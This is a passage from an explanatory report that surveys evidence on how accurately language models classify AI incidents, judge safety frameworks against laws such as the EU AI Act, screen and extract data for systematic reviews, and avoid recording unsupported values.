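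A pass means less when people barely agree with each other. By default, the test lets disagreement grow by a tenth. Human agreement of 0.8 can therefore fall only to 0.78 and still pass, but agreement of 0.31, as on the tracker's severity scale, can fall to about 0.24.

### Larger and fairer comparisons

Earlier tests of incident classification don't settle the question. *Advancing AI Incidents Classification* (Chen, Do and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's labels with manual ones on only 17 incidents. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used 200 and found GPT-4 Turbo 87% accurate at identifying the actions taken to repair harm and 79% accurate at identifying who was responsible for those actions. It's hard to say whether 79% is good without knowing how often two people would agree on the same cases.

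The best evidence in the models' favour comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* by Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026). They had GPT-5-mini sort the responses to incidents, such as investigations, lawsuits and compensation, into 32 categories. Two people independently labelled 300 of the same records without seeing the model's answers. The model agreed with each person more closely (kappa of 0.84 and 0.88) than they agreed with each other (0.76), and these figures are directly comparable.

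The task was narrower than classifying an incident from scratch, though. The people labelled responses that the model had already extracted from the articles, so the test couldn't detect anything lost in the extraction. Agreement was also poor in some categories. For protections against conflicts of interest, kappa was 0.17 between the two people and 0.21 between the model and one of them.

Mengesha and colleagues ran a smaller comparison between the older Claude 3.5 Haiku and three or four human raters, who judged whether incidents matched a precise question, such as one about injuries involving self-driving vehicles. For the overall decision on that question, average kappa was 0.69 between the model and people, and 0.56 between people. But on whether the harmful event itself had occurred, kappa was 0.51 between the model and people and 0.80 between people, a serious weakness that the overall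 score does not show.

Newer models may do better still. Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to label incidents by risk type, by who suffered the harm, and by which companies provided or deployed the system. On 100 incidents, its agreement with a human coder was very high, with a kappa of 0.92, but there was no second human coder to show how well humans agree with each other. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed with Opus less often on deployers (0.66 to 0.84) than on risk types (0.88 to 0.90). Deployers were also the difficult field in the Williams case. Because the two models come from the same family, they may share mistakes that comparing their labels can't reveal.

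Even a well-tested classifier can be unreliable for a particular category. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three models vote on how to classify 6,639 incidents, mostly software security flaws. They used human checks to estimate each category's precision, the share of incidents placed in it that belonged there. Precision was 93% for the best categories and 13% for the worst, a narrow class of attacks on the databases that AI systems search.

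Someone who quotes the MIT tracker's count for a single subdomain therefore needs to know that subdomain's error rate, which can't be estimated from ten incidents spread across 24 subdomains.

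## Can a language model judge documents against a law or audit standard?

To judge a document against a law or standard, the checker has to interpret the requirement, weigh evidence that may satisfy only part of it, and give a verdict. This takes more than copying or labelling what the document contains.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 safety frameworks by hand on 65 criteria. A safety framework is a company's published policy for managing the catastrophic risks of its most advanced models. One criterion is whether the framework sets a risk tolerance, the maximum risk the company will accept. The tolerance must be explicit and cover every type of risk, but it can be a described scenario instead of a number.

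Suppose a framework contains these three (invented) sentences:

- "We will not release a model that poses an unacceptable risk."
- "We will not release a model that makes a biological attack with 1,000 deaths more than 1% likely in any year."
- "We may consider delaying a release if cyber risks are severe."

All three are about limits on risk, and an extraction tool could copy them accurately, but only the second sets a tolerance. The first leaves "unacceptable" undefined, and the "may" in the third means it doesn't commit the company to anything. This framework therefore has a tolerance for biological risk but none for cyber risk, and the checker has to decide how much credit to give it. On the team's scale, 25% means "partially addressed" and 50% means "moderately addressed". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about which applies.

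All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more reviewed it. The team wrote over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions. With this much work involved, people would understandably want a language model to do some of it.

### How models compare with lawyers

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on the EU AI Act. The Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to write technical documentation showing that they comply. Companies rarely publish this documentation, so the team used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to generate 120 excerpts about fictional AI systems with eight different uses. Each excerpt covered one system and one of five articles of the Act. For two thirds of the excerpts, the team steered gpt-4.1-mini towards a particular violation of the article.

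Six people with legal training, some of them still students, provided the reference standard. Three of them rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 on how likely the system was to comply. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. One rater was consistently strict and another consistently lenient, and without those two alpha would have been 0.786. On one credit-scoring excerpt, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5.

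The team then compared each model's ratings with the median of the three human ratings. The table shows five of the ten models. Rank correlation measures how closely a model's ordering of the excerpts, from least to most compliant, matches the order given by the human median. The last column shows how far the model's ratings were above or below that median on average.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Average error (points) |
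|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | −0.15 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.74 |

One of the best results came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was more than one point off on only 7 of the 120 excerpts. Current models are probably better.

GPT-4o's result is more worrying than its kappa suggests, because it rated the excerpts almost half a point too high, even though it ordered them about as well as GPT-5 did. o3 mini rated 54% of the excerpts above the human median and only 2% below it. A regulator mostly needs to know whether a document complies, and these models would pass too many that don't. Half of the ten models were too lenient on average and half too strict, but the lenient ones were further off. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its bias but made its other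 scores worse.

These results may not fully carry over to real compliance files. The legal experts found the excerpts plausible, with a median rating of 4 out of 5, but the writer was told to include a particular violation in most of them, so there was usually something definite to find. In a real file, the evidence on one article may be spread over many documents, or missing. It is also easier to agree with the median of three people than with any one of them, as with the consensus labels in the MIT pilot, so a kappa of 0.86 doesn't show that Gemini is more reliable than a lawyer. No court has yet interpreted these parts of the Act, so the reference standard is what a few people think the law means.

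*Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) found a different kind of error, in which a model answered "low risk" when experts thought there was too little information to decide. The model generated 138 uses of AI and sorted them by their risk level under the EU AI Act. Experts agreed with 90% of the labels, much better than most models did on the same levels in the MIT pilot, but all 14 disagreements were of this kind. This is a problem in auditing, where "not enough evidence" is often the correct verdict.

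### Mentioning a risk is not the same as covering it

Tests on real documents are rarer and mostly small. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* classifies more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar texts, most of them American, by the AI risks they cover. A text scores 1 for a risk it doesn't mention, 2 for a brief mention and 3 for detailed measures.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives its scoring rules in full, including a warning about "governance failure". A law that creates an oversight committee counts as covering this risk only if it also describes how such a structure might fail.

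According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the model's classifications tend to credit texts with covering a risk when they merely contain governance-related language. Governance failure is also one of the most-covered risks on the map, and some of that apparent coverage may be the model's mistake. Hung and colleagues used the same classifications for 684 federal documents and concluded that governance risks get more attention than most social and environmental ones.

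*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that maintains the documents, reports that the team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are too few to measure the model's errors, though they may be enough to choose a model. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says systematic validation is still under way, with spot-checks in the meantime.

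Japan's AI Safety Institute got worse results on a vaguer task. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) had five models rate, from 0 to 5, how similar pairs of real policy documents were on each of 15 topics. Three AI safety researchers did the same for two of the pairs. The models differed from the researchers by one to two points on average, while the researchers differed from each other by only about 0.8, calculated from the published scores. The researchers had read the models' summaries and comparisons before scoring, which would tend to bring their scores closer to the models'. The paper gives the average size of the differences but not their direction, so the models may have been too generous, too harsh or erratic. Semitsu and colleagues think a more detailed scoring guide and worked examples would have helped. The models were fairly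 small or openly available, not the strongest of their time.

Models do better on narrower questions. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a model to check whether 200 of the world's largest companies acknowledge AI risks in their annual reports and other public documents. On whether any risk was present, agreement (kappa) was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and people, and 0.43 to 0.72 between people. But an acknowledgement counted even if the company described no response to the risk, and identifying an acknowledgement takes much less judgement than deciding whether a response is adequate. People also reviewed all of the model's classifications.

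Automated scoring of model cards has the opposite problem, because the question is too vague for people to agree on the correct scores. For *MetaGAI* (2026), two doctoral students rated the quality of 100 machine-generated model and data cards, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.44. A model could therefore match one student closely and still be far from the other. The *AI Transparency Atlas* pipeline labels each item of real documentation "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent" by a majority vote of three models. *AI Transparency Atlas* reports no comparison with human scorers, so we don't know how accurate the labels are or whether they tend to be too generous or too strict.

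### What an audit of a frontier developer examines

The tests so far all involve reading, but *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a much wider job for outside auditors of the leading AI companies. They would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would look at the whole company, since a model can cause harm inside it without reaching the public. They would also need confidential material, including details of training, records of decisions, and interviews with staff.

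Most of this involves some paperwork that a model could check, but the paperwork rarely settles the question:

| The auditor's question | What a model could check on paper | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company's policy meet the law? | The policy's text against each requirement | Legal judgement where the wording is vague |
| Did the company follow its policy? | Approvals, waivers and test reports | Access to the full records, and interviews with staff |
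| Does the AI system behave as claimed? | Whether reported results match the test logs | New tests on the system |
| Could someone steal the model? | Security policies and access lists | Inspections and attempted break-ins |

A system at the bank BNP Paribas gives a rough idea of what share of requirements depends on human review or written declarations. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system reviews language models before deployment, using 18 technical requirements that outside researchers derived from the EU AI Act. Benchmark tests on the model itself supply the scores for 12 of them. Of the other six, the bank measures one (energy use), sends two to named reviewers and relies on written declarations for three.

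A document checker could also help with another problem at the bank. Staff write the release documentation after the tests, so if somebody reruns a test, the filed document may describe the old result. In one review, somebody asked which tests had produced a score of 0.50, and a colleague had to search a 209-line log for the ten relevant answers. VERA deals with this by tying each document to a test run. Where no such link exists, a model could do the dull work of matching reports to logs.

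A language model can check a company's logs only if they exist. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out that after something goes wrong, investigators need to know which version was running, who approved it and which rules somebody had waived. Companies often scatter this information across logs, configuration files and email threads, or never record it. A model can organize the records it receives, but it can't show the auditor an email that the company left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, even for human auditors.

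### Why more of this work is coming

Laws in three US states will now produce more documents to judge. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it's legally unclear what counts as a violation. Somebody will have to decide whether a company has broken a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

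New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will also require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes furthest with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, which leaves little time to decide what evidence should be enough to pass.

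In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Under the code, they send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

### Cheap checks and good prose

Supporters of automated checking first point to cost. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that assessing one system under the EU AI Act can take two and a half days and cost €7,500, which is hardest on small companies. A model can read the system's documents for very little money, so it can read them again a week later. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends automated monitoring between full audits.

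Language models may be most useful for comparing versions of a document. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. A model could compare each new version with the previous one the day it is published. Leniency would also matter less, because a model that rates the new version too highly has probably rated the old one too highly as well.

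The objection is that checking documents rewards companies for writing well. Stelling and colleagues largely concede this about their own scores, which measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. They put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, partly because Meta's wording was more explicit. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than the frameworks, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. G42, an Emirati company, came third in Stelling and colleagues' scoring with 24%, and SaferAI, the organisation behind that scoring, had helped write G42's framework. The score can't show whether G42 has better safety practices than most of its rivals, though it may well have. Marino and colleagues add that developers could tailor their documents to get a favourable result from the model that reads them.

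The people on Stelling's team had the same trouble, so it is not specific to language models. But models make checking documents cheaper, which could tempt regulators to accept a document check as the audit.

If the law requires a company to publish a commitment and the commitment is missing, a failed document check is still a finding in itself. A pass is much weaker evidence, especially when a model does the checking, because several of the errors above (o3 mini's high ratings, the credit for governance language, "low risk" where experts wanted more information) turn doubtful cases into passes. xAI's framework would have passed a check for a promise to share evaluation results, yet the company released Grok 4 without a model card.

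## How much do language models miss?

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have spent years testing whether models can carry out systematic reviews. A systematic review gathers all the research on one question, such as whether a vaccine is worth its cost, and summarises it. The reviewers first write rules for which studies count, then search databases, screen the results by title and abstract, read the full text of whatever remains, and copy data from each included study into a table. Guidelines recommend that at least two experts do each step independently, which reduces errors.

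People who compile transparency indexes and incident databases do much the same work as systematic reviewers. A finished review lists the studies that belong in it, so a researcher can rerun any step with a model and count what the model missed. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, found 229 studies that had tested language models on systematic review tasks by December 2025.

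### Search

In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots to search PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on a radioactive treatment for advanced prostate cancer. They compared the results with the 18 articles included in their own published review on the same question. In April 2025 the best chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 13 of the 18 (72%) and listed nothing that didn't belong. ChatGPT found 9, Grok 8, Mistral's Le Chat 3 and DeepSeek 2, while Claude replied that it had no access to the database. Two months earlier, the best result had been 8.

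Finding 13 of only 18 articles is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 49% to 88%. The team kept its prompts simple to imitate a novice, so the test reflects casual use fairly well but is a poor guide to the performance of purpose-built tools, such as the agent that looked for AI companies' disclosures.

### Screening

Screening tests are much larger, and models do better in most of them. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested otto-SR, which screens studies and extracts their data. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) used reviews from Cochrane, which is known for its strict methods. *Validation of Synthesa AI, a Large Language Model-Based Screening Tool* covers 17 published analyses, and *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic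 reviews* covers five review projects. Two other tests each used a single review. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* (2025) ran the tool ISLaR 2.0 on studies of whether pneumococcal vaccines are worth their cost. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) used a review on a vaguer subject, what people's gaze means in social situations.

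| Test | Records screened | Models' sensitivity | People's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 32,357 | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Sanghera and colleagues, development set | 800 | up to 100% | up to 77.5% |
| Synthesa AI | 270,626 | 100% | – |
| Five review projects | 11,389 | 77–100% | – |
| ISLaR 2.0, abstracts | 160 | 90% | – |
| Figalová and colleagues | 1,131 | 66–84% | 82–83% |

People missed about a fifth of the eligible records in all three tests that measured human performance. Presenting the otto-SR results at a conference, Cao (2026) calls the system's performance "superhuman", which these figures support for screening medical abstracts. The perfect scores need more caution. Sanghera and colleagues used their 800 records both to choose the best prompts and to score them, which inflates those prompts' scores. Synthesa AI found all 163 eligible studies, but a tool that misses 1% of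 such studies would still get a perfect score about one time in five.

Language models did worst at screening papers on gaze, even though the models tested (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1) were much newer than those Sanghera and colleagues used. A paper can mention eye tracking without being about what a look means, so the screener has to interpret the paper's subject instead of matching a topic. Many decisions in AI oversight also require interpretation. Deciding whether an article describes harm from an AI system is more like the gaze task than like deciding whether a study is a randomised trial of drug X.

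The models also seemed to miss more when they read more at once. GPT-5.4 found 83% of the eligible records when given files of about 100 records, but 67% when given all 1,131 in one file. Gemini 3 dropped from 77% to 66%. Figalová and colleagues didn't design the study to isolate the cause, but anyone who pastes a year's incident reports into one prompt should expect a similar drop.

Two identical runs of GPT-5.4 missed mostly the same records, so running the model again recovered little. The runs missed 55 and 54 of the 316 eligible records, and 40 of these were missed by both. If the misses had been independent, both runs would have missed only about 9 of the same records (55 × 54 ÷ 316). Together the two runs found 87% of the eligible records, while the review's lead researcher and a team of four assistants together found 98%. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because a paper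 could count as eligible only if at least one of four first-round screenings had selected it, and people did two of those screenings.

That rule points to a general weakness in these scores. A paper that everybody misses never enters the reference standard, so it doesn't count as a miss. Finding such papers requires checking the discarded records, as Zabaleta and Lin (2026) did in *SciLitBench*. Their screening system, which combined several models, had found every relevant record in their test set. They ran it on 40,981 new records, and it discarded 36,816. They then read 500 of the discarded records and found 2 relevant ones.

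An error rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but across the whole pile it comes to about 147 relevant records. The system had correctly kept 1,767, so its sensitivity on the new records was about 92%:

1,767 ÷ (1,767 + 147) ≈ 0.92

Since the estimate depends on just two misses, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 77% to 99%. 

Misses also accumulate across steps. ISLaR found 90% of the eligible abstracts and then 91% of the eligible papers among the full texts it could assess. But by the end of screening, it had kept only 59 (84%) of the 70 papers that people had kept.

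### Extraction

When ISLaR extracted facts stated in the text of 21 papers, it had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.42. Both figures depend on the team's decision to count wrong values as false positives rather than misses. For example, if a paper gave its costs in 2015 dollars and ISLaR recorded 2012, that was a false positive. The 0.98 therefore means only that ISLaR rarely left a field blank when the paper had an answer. It recorded the right value 87.8% of the time for facts in the text and 48.3% of the time for facts in tables.

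Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, found the opposite pattern, in which models had high precision but left out many values. They had three models extract data from 58 medical trials and compared the results with data that people had extracted from the same papers. Missing values made up 88% of all errors. The table shows recall (sensitivity) with a general prompt and with one written for the medical subject.

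| Model | Statistical results | Study quality | Study information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.73 | 0.63 → 0.81 |
| Grok 3 | 0.39 → 0.70 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.75 → 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 → 0.38 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.52 → 0.76 |

The custom prompts raised recall by 15 percentage points on average and lowered precision by less than one point. They worked partly because they named the outcomes to look for, such as bone density at the hip. The reference answers contained only the outcomes that the original reviewers had used, and the general prompt didn't specify which ones those were. Some errors that look like careless reading were therefore caused by poor instructions. ISLaR's prompt included definitions and sample passages for its fields, which may be one reason ISLaR left so few of them blank.

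Precision is almost no guide to how much a model misses. Zabaleta and Lin had 22 openly available models extract six kinds of information from 888 papers. The best models gave the right publication year 97% of the time, but no model recovered more than 30% of the papers' evaluation results or 25% of their stated limitations. Llama 3 70B had the highest precision on evaluation results, at 92%, but its recall was 1%. Someone who spot-checked its entries would have found nearly all of them correct and might not have noticed that 99% of the results were missing.

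Stronger models show the same drop from simple fields to difficult ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* tested Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on extracting 22 facts from each of 91 papers. Accuracy was 89–93% on simple categories but 3–16% on facts that required clinical judgement or information from several sections. The second range is probably too low, because an answer had to match the experts' exactly. All four models scored zero on one field only because they recorded the answer in a different form from the experts. The most common error was putting a fact in the wrong category rather than leaving it out.

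By contrast, otto-SR recorded 93.1% of 4,495 data points correctly, compared with 79.7% for people. A well-built system can extract medical data more accurately than a typical researcher, but a good model given an ordinary prompt may be far less accurate than such a system.

### Why models leave things out

Tables cause many of the errors, because the meaning of a number in a large table depends on its row, its column and often a subheading several lines above. ISLaR had particular difficulty when subheadings separated age groups, and it often recorded "NA" for a value that was there. Company documents can cause the same problems. If a model card reports a safety test in a table with one column per model version, a checker can easily read the wrong column or report no value.

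Other facts have no fixed place in the text. In the trials Li and colleagues used, patient details often appeared in ordinary sentences with no standard wording, and the models tended to pick up only fragments of them. Methods with conventional labels, such as "blinded", were easier to find, which explains why the custom prompts barely improved the study-quality column.

When Li and colleagues gave each model the paper and its own answers and asked for corrections, recall rose by only 1.8 points. Combining the answers of all three models raised recall by 5.9 points, but nearly all the benefit went to the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, which gained 14 points, while Grok 3 gained nothing.

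People miss things too. ISLaR correctly extracted ten values that every human reviewer had marked as absent. The study attributes their misses to fatigue, which doesn't affect a model in the same way.

### "Not found" and "not read"

Some omissions happen because the model never received the document in a readable form. One automated check of a transparency index record returned the verdict "unverifiable" after the checker received a PDF's raw code instead of its text. The verdict looked like a finding about the company's evidence, but the checker hadn't read that evidence.

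Failure to retrieve the relevant text from a document can account for most of a tool's errors. In *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis*, Konet, Thomas and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 extract facts from ten papers. It was right 68.8% of the time when it used an add-on to open the PDFs, and every time when the researchers pasted in the relevant text.

Document length can have the same effect. In Zabaleta and Lin's test, Llama 3 70B gave the correct publication year for only 12% of papers, while Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size that accepts much longer documents, was correct for 96%. Llama 3 can surely recognise a year, so the most likely explanation is that most papers were too long for it to process properly. Zabaleta and Lin counted unusable outputs as errors, which is reasonable for ranking models but doesn't separate them from wrong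 answers.

A dataset should distinguish "not found" from "not read". "Not found" should mean that the checker read the whole document and the fact wasn't there. If the file didn't open, or the text stopped halfway, the entry should be "not read", and someone should fetch the document again. Sollini and colleagues did roughly this when they recorded Claude's search result as not available instead of zero. Ordinary software can catch many unreadable or incomplete files before a model sees them, by testing whether a file contains readable words and whether the text runs to the last page.

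The distinction matters more for an index than for a medical review. A reviewer who can't open a paper usually knows the paper exists and can ask a library for it. If an index records an unopened document as "not disclosed", the failure to open it becomes a public claim about a company.

### How good are the tests?

Lai and colleagues rated how well the 229 studies reported their methods, across 440 tasks. The average score was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about the study's protocol. For nearly half the tasks, the studies claimed that the model was ready for practical use, almost always with qualifications.

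In a fair test, researchers set aside the final questions before anyone starts improving the prompt. The MIT pilot didn't do this and scored its revised prompt on the same ten incidents. The most worrying figure is that in 99.8% of the tasks, the study didn't report setting the questions aside first. Some teams may have done it without mentioning it, but readers can't tell which, so it's safest to treat the published scores as somewhat too high.

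Models can also find the answers online. Sollini and colleagues had to drop Grok from their extraction test because it found their published review on the web and presented the review's table. Similarly, an agent that searches the web for a company's disclosures may find last year's edition of the index and copy its scores, including its mistakes.

*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* notes that most tests of extraction used a single model, a small dataset or one run, and that several used models to grade their own answers. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) points out that earlier screening studies relied heavily on older models and Cochrane's standardised reviews. On two non-Cochrane reviews, it found that performance varied widely between models.

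### Do the results carry over to AI oversight?

Journal articles are unusually convenient to work with because they have an abstract, a methods section and a fixed final version, and databases list nearly all of them. A company may spread the same amount of information over a model card, a help page and three blog posts, and may change any of them at any time. *Evaluating GPT‐4's efficacy in screening and extracting data* (Khraisha, Put and colleagues, 2024) came closer to these conditions by including several languages and grey literature, meaning reports published outside journals. GPT-4 was as accurate as people on some tasks, but it is now a very old model. The Stanford test remains the most direct evidence. In that test, the agent missed information that people had found on 8 indicators per company. News stories are probably easier to read than journal articles or company documents,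 since they are short and usually put the main event first.

Real cases in the OECD monitor may be no rarer than eligible studies were in some of the five review projects. If 10 to 30 of the monitor's 1,000 daily events are real cases, the rate is 1–3%, while eligible studies made up between 0.5% and 14% of the records in the review projects. But rarity does make misses harder to measure. At 1%, someone would have to read about 10,000 events to find 100 real cases on which to test a model.

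The biggest difference is what a miss turns into. Suppose a checker finds 90% of what is there and never reports anything false. In the largest of the five review projects, 20 of 3,966 records were eligible. The checker would miss 2 of them, so about 0.05% of its exclusions would be wrong, and nobody publishes a list of exclusions as findings anyway. Now give the same checker a company that has disclosed 80 of an index's 100 indicators. It would miss 8 and correctly report the other 20 as undisclosed:

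8 ÷ (8 + 20) ≈ 29%

Nearly 30% of the model's "not disclosed" labels for the company would be wrong. For a company that had disclosed only 14 indicators, the figure would be under 2%. A sensitivity that is respectable in medicine can therefore make an index unreliable for the most open companies, because their "not disclosed" labels are the most likely to be wrong.

However, current models probably miss less than the older models used in these tests. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, already considered most published screening tests technologically outdated. ISLaR ran on a version of GPT-4 from April 2024, and the newest models in any of these tests, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, date from no later than March 2026. Models in use in December 2026 probably read tables and long documents much better, so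 the worst extraction figures are likely out of date. Better models should help less where the instructions don't say what counts, as in the review of gaze, and not at all where the model never receives the document.

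## How often do language models record something the source does not say?

Besides leaving facts out, a language model can fill a field with a value the source doesn't support. There are at least four kinds of this mistake, although people tend to call them all hallucinations, and a check that catches one kind may miss the others.

### Four kinds of wrong value

Most of these cases are in a database of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a transition temperature. In *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model*, Lu (2026) had a model read about 26,000 physics papers and record each material's transition temperature, in kelvin (K), along with other properties.

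A model invents a value when it records one that appears nowhere in the source. Only this error is hallucination in the strict sense. For example, if a paper described only a material's crystal structure and the model recorded a transition temperature of 12 K, the model would have invented the temperature.

A model can also record a value from the source for the wrong subject. When one paragraph gave temperatures for two superconductors, the model recorded magnesium diboride's 39 K for a copper oxide.

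A predicted value can end up recorded as a measurement. Physicists had calculated that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen would superconduct at 288 K, roughly the temperature of a cool room, and the database listed that figure as the compound's transition temperature.

Finally, the source can be wrong, in which case an accurate copy is wrong too. In Lu's paper, for example, two models checked 500 of the database's records, and Lu writes that they gave the same answer on 470. But by Lu's breakdown, they both accepted 453 records and both rejected 27, which makes 480. The 470 may be a count of the records on which they agreed on every question, since two models can reject the same record for different reasons. Even so, anyone who copied Lu's sentence into a table would have the wrong number, despite citing the paper correctly.

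### Measured rates

Few studies count invented values separately from other wrong values, so the published rates are hard to compare. The company Elicit reports one of the lowest rates for its tool, which finds and screens studies and extracts their data for systematic reviews. It says the tool had a hallucination rate of 1.0% across 5,100 data points in a randomized noninferiority trial, the same rate as experienced human reviewers.

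A noninferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, so the result means little without the margin. Suppose that each method produced half of the 5,100 data points and that both had a rate of 1.0%. The true difference could then be up to about half a percentage point in either direction, which would be enough to show noninferiority with a margin of one point but not a quarter of a point. Elicit's announcement gives neither the margin nor a definition of hallucination, so it is unclear whether a real number taken from the wrong column would have counted. For now, the 1.0% is best treated as a company's claim about its own product.

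The part of the claim about people is plausible. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025) compared people extracting data without AI with people verifying a model's extractions. Adjudicators didn't know which method had produced each answer. Without AI, 98.9% of the recorded values were correct, so about 1% were wrong. When people verified a model's extractions, 99.2% were correct. People do mistype and read from the wrong line, but they seldom make up a number.

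Results from other tests of Elicit vary widely. Elicit itself reports the best one, in which the German consultancy VDI/VDE counted 1,502 correct extractions and 9 incorrect ones. In *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues checked Elicit's answers against published Cochrane reviews, but they work for Pfizer and Elicit, so their test isn't independent either.

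Three tests came from outside the company. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, compared the data that Elicit and ChatGPT extracted with data that two people had extracted. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, tested Elicit on 20 medical trials. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* (2025) scores both Elicit and people against consensus answers for 43 studies of psychological factors in skin conditions.

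| Test | Size | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trial cited by Elicit | 5,100 data points | 1.0% hallucinated |
| VDI/VDE, reported by Elicit | 1,511 extractions | 0.6% incorrect |
| Tang and colleagues | 319 tasks | 4.4% inaccurate |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | about 175 values | 4% "confabulated" (Elicit and ChatGPT) |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 20 trials | 4.3% "deviating" |
| *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* | 602 data points | 18.6% inaccurate |

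The 4% from Helms Andersen and colleagues is the independent figure closest to a hallucination rate. It is based on only seven cases, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 8%. Bianchi and colleagues also rated 45.7% of Elicit's answers "partially equal" to the human ones, which could include both harmless differences in detail and real mistakes.

Elicit got 18.6% wrong and people got 13.3% wrong in the same test, so Elicit did much less badly than its error rate alone suggests. The difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't make the two equally good, because a test can fail to detect a real difference. A noninferiority trial addresses this problem by testing whether one method is worse than another by less than a set margin, so it would be useful to know the margin in Elicit's trial.

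Wrong values are more common in some kinds of data than in others. In a health-economics case study, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, AI-assisted extraction got 13% of values wrong and left 8% out. It got 25% of costs wrong, compared with 9% of patient characteristics. In the medical trials that Li and colleagues used, by contrast, omissions were a much larger problem than wrong values.

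Language models can easily attach a value to the wrong subject when a table contains many similar numbers. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes an attempt to copy one cancer trial's subgroup results using a single prompt. Of the 12 rows, 8 contained at least one error and 2 were missing. *Fit for purpose* (2026), a comparison of general-purpose models with purpose-built tools, reports 38 cases in which Claude merged table cells. Merging cells can assign one patient group's result to another, even when every number appears in the source.

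Keeping only the answers on which two models agree can reduce hallucinations. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* cites a test with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus in which this cut hallucinations from about 2.5% to 0.25%, though two models can also agree on the same mistake.

### Telling the model not to guess

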